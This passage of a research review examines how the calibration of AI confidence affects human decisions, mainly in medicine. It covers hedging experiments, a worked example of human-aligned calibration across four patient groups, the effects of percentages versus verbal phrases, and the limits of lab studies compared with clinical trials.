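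Less experienced readers may therefore depend most on the number being right. But a written interpretation changed along with each percentage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the percentage. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether sound estimates helped. The errors it tested were also larger than is typical of miscalibration. A model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points would do less harm in each case, though its errors might be harder to notice.

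Underconfidence can also make AI advice less helpful. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people gained less accuracy from an underconfident AI than from a well-calibrated one because they more often failed to use its advice.

Hedging only some of an AI's errors may make the others look safer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedged statements in a non-medical task. When the researchers hedged exactly the AI's wrong contributions, people's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, people accepted the unhedged errors 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any hedging.

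*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) is the clearest experiment on calibration itself, although it used an image classifier and not a language model. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised first with the correct answers and then with the classifier, which was right 94% of the time. One group saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. Another saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, and a third saw only its answers. All three groups then took a test without help.

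Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. According to the curve fitted to its answers, cells it rated at 90% were cancerous roughly 68% of the time before seeing those probabilities and 77% after. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them. The experiment tested what people had learned, not how well they decided with the classifier's help, so it does not support showing doctors miscalibrated risks. It suggests that a very accurate model's calibrated confidence can be a poor guide to how confident people who know much less should be.

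Other evidence suggests that a model's confidence affects how sure people are of themselves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's self-confidence moved lastingly towards the AI's average confidence, which made the initially overconfident majority worse calibrated.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Taking calibrated probabilities at face value is best only for someone with no other information about the patient. A doctor can see that a patient is pale and sweating, and the patient knows how this pain compares with earlier ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a model's probabilities may no longer be calibrated once the reader takes such information into account. Trusting the probabilities over that information can then make the decision worse.

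Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that sensibly combining the model's confidence with the doctor's own can also fail. Suppose a model and a doctor assess 1,000 patients, and a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, so the threshold for referral is a probability of about 17%.

| Model's stated risk | Doctor | Patients | Emergencies | Actual risk |
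|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not worried | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | Worried | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 10% | Not worried | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 10% | Worried | 300 | 36 | 12% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 25 of the 500 patients it puts at 5% have an emergency, as do 50 of the 500 it puts at 10%. The doctor's worry is also informative, because the risk is 15% among patients who worry the doctor and 2% among the rest. Yet the only patients whose risk is above the threshold are those who worry the doctor and whom the model puts at 5%. This could happen if the doctor's worry about patients at 10% mostly reflects symptoms already included in the model's estimate, while the worry about patients at 5% comes from information the model doesn't have.

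Few doctors would refer a worrying patient when the model's probability is 5% and send home an equally worrying one when it is 10%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person uses a monotone rule, under which a higher probability from either the doctor or the model never makes referral less likely. The best monotone rule here is to refer nobody, which misses 75 emergencies for a total loss of 375. Referring only the 100 patients in the second row is not monotone, but it would reduce the loss to 325, with 75 needless referrals and 50 missed emergencies.

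The proposed remedy is human alignment, which requires that the actual risk never falls as either the model's or the person's confidence rises. If this holds, at least one monotone decision rule does as well as the best possible rule. Multicalibration with respect to the person's own confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the example, the model would ask for the doctor's view first and then state a risk of 0%, 25%, 7% or 12%, so the doctor could simply refer patients whose stated risk is above 17%. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows that perfect alignment can also make the best rule easier to learn from experience.

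*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with help from an AI. Their decisions were better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and adjusting the AI's confidence by multicalibration improved both alignment and decisions. This would be harder to do in a hospital, which would have to record each doctor's judgement before showing the AI's confidence, and collect enough outcomes for every combination of the two.

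### Percentages and phrases

A reader can compare a percentage with a decision threshold, whereas "unlikely" could describe a risk of either 8% or 10%, and people interpret the word differently. But readers may misunderstand what a percentage refers to. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some thought a confidence of 85% meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought such a figure meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it themselves.

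Warren and colleagues then compared percentages, labels, confidence wording and sources in an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people found an answer, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Because the experiment measured opinions of the answers, it doesn't settle which format leads to better decisions. Naming the event next to its probability, as in "a 10% chance that you need emergency care today", is a reasonable choice because it rules out the misreadings from the interviews.

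General warnings are a weak substitute for information about a particular answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of health chatbots reduced people's trust in the chatbots and their willingness to follow the chatbots' advice, but didn't change how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on one.

### From experiments to practice

Participants in the medical experiments worked on written cases or exam questions and knew they were being tested. Errors were also common, with half of the recommendations wrong in the trial by Qazi and colleagues and about a quarter wrong in the study by Khanna and colleagues. If a model is wrong in only 5% of cases, a warning signal can catch far fewer errors, and most of its false alarms will make doctors doubt good advice.

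Sessions in these two studies lasted about 60 to 75 minutes, too short to show whether doctors learn how reliable a number is or start to ignore it. Neither these studies nor the one on breast imaging included decision time as a main outcome, though an extra minute per patient could matter in a busy clinic.

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* shows that trials in real clinics are possible. In that cluster-randomised trial in Kenya, GPT-4o reviewed clinical officers' entries in patient records and displayed colour-coded alerts. But the colours represented the severity of a problem, not the model's confidence, so the trial can't isolate the effect of a stated probability. Isolating that effect would require giving comparable groups of clinicians the same advice with well-calibrated probabilities,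 poorly calibrated ones or none, then following their patients.
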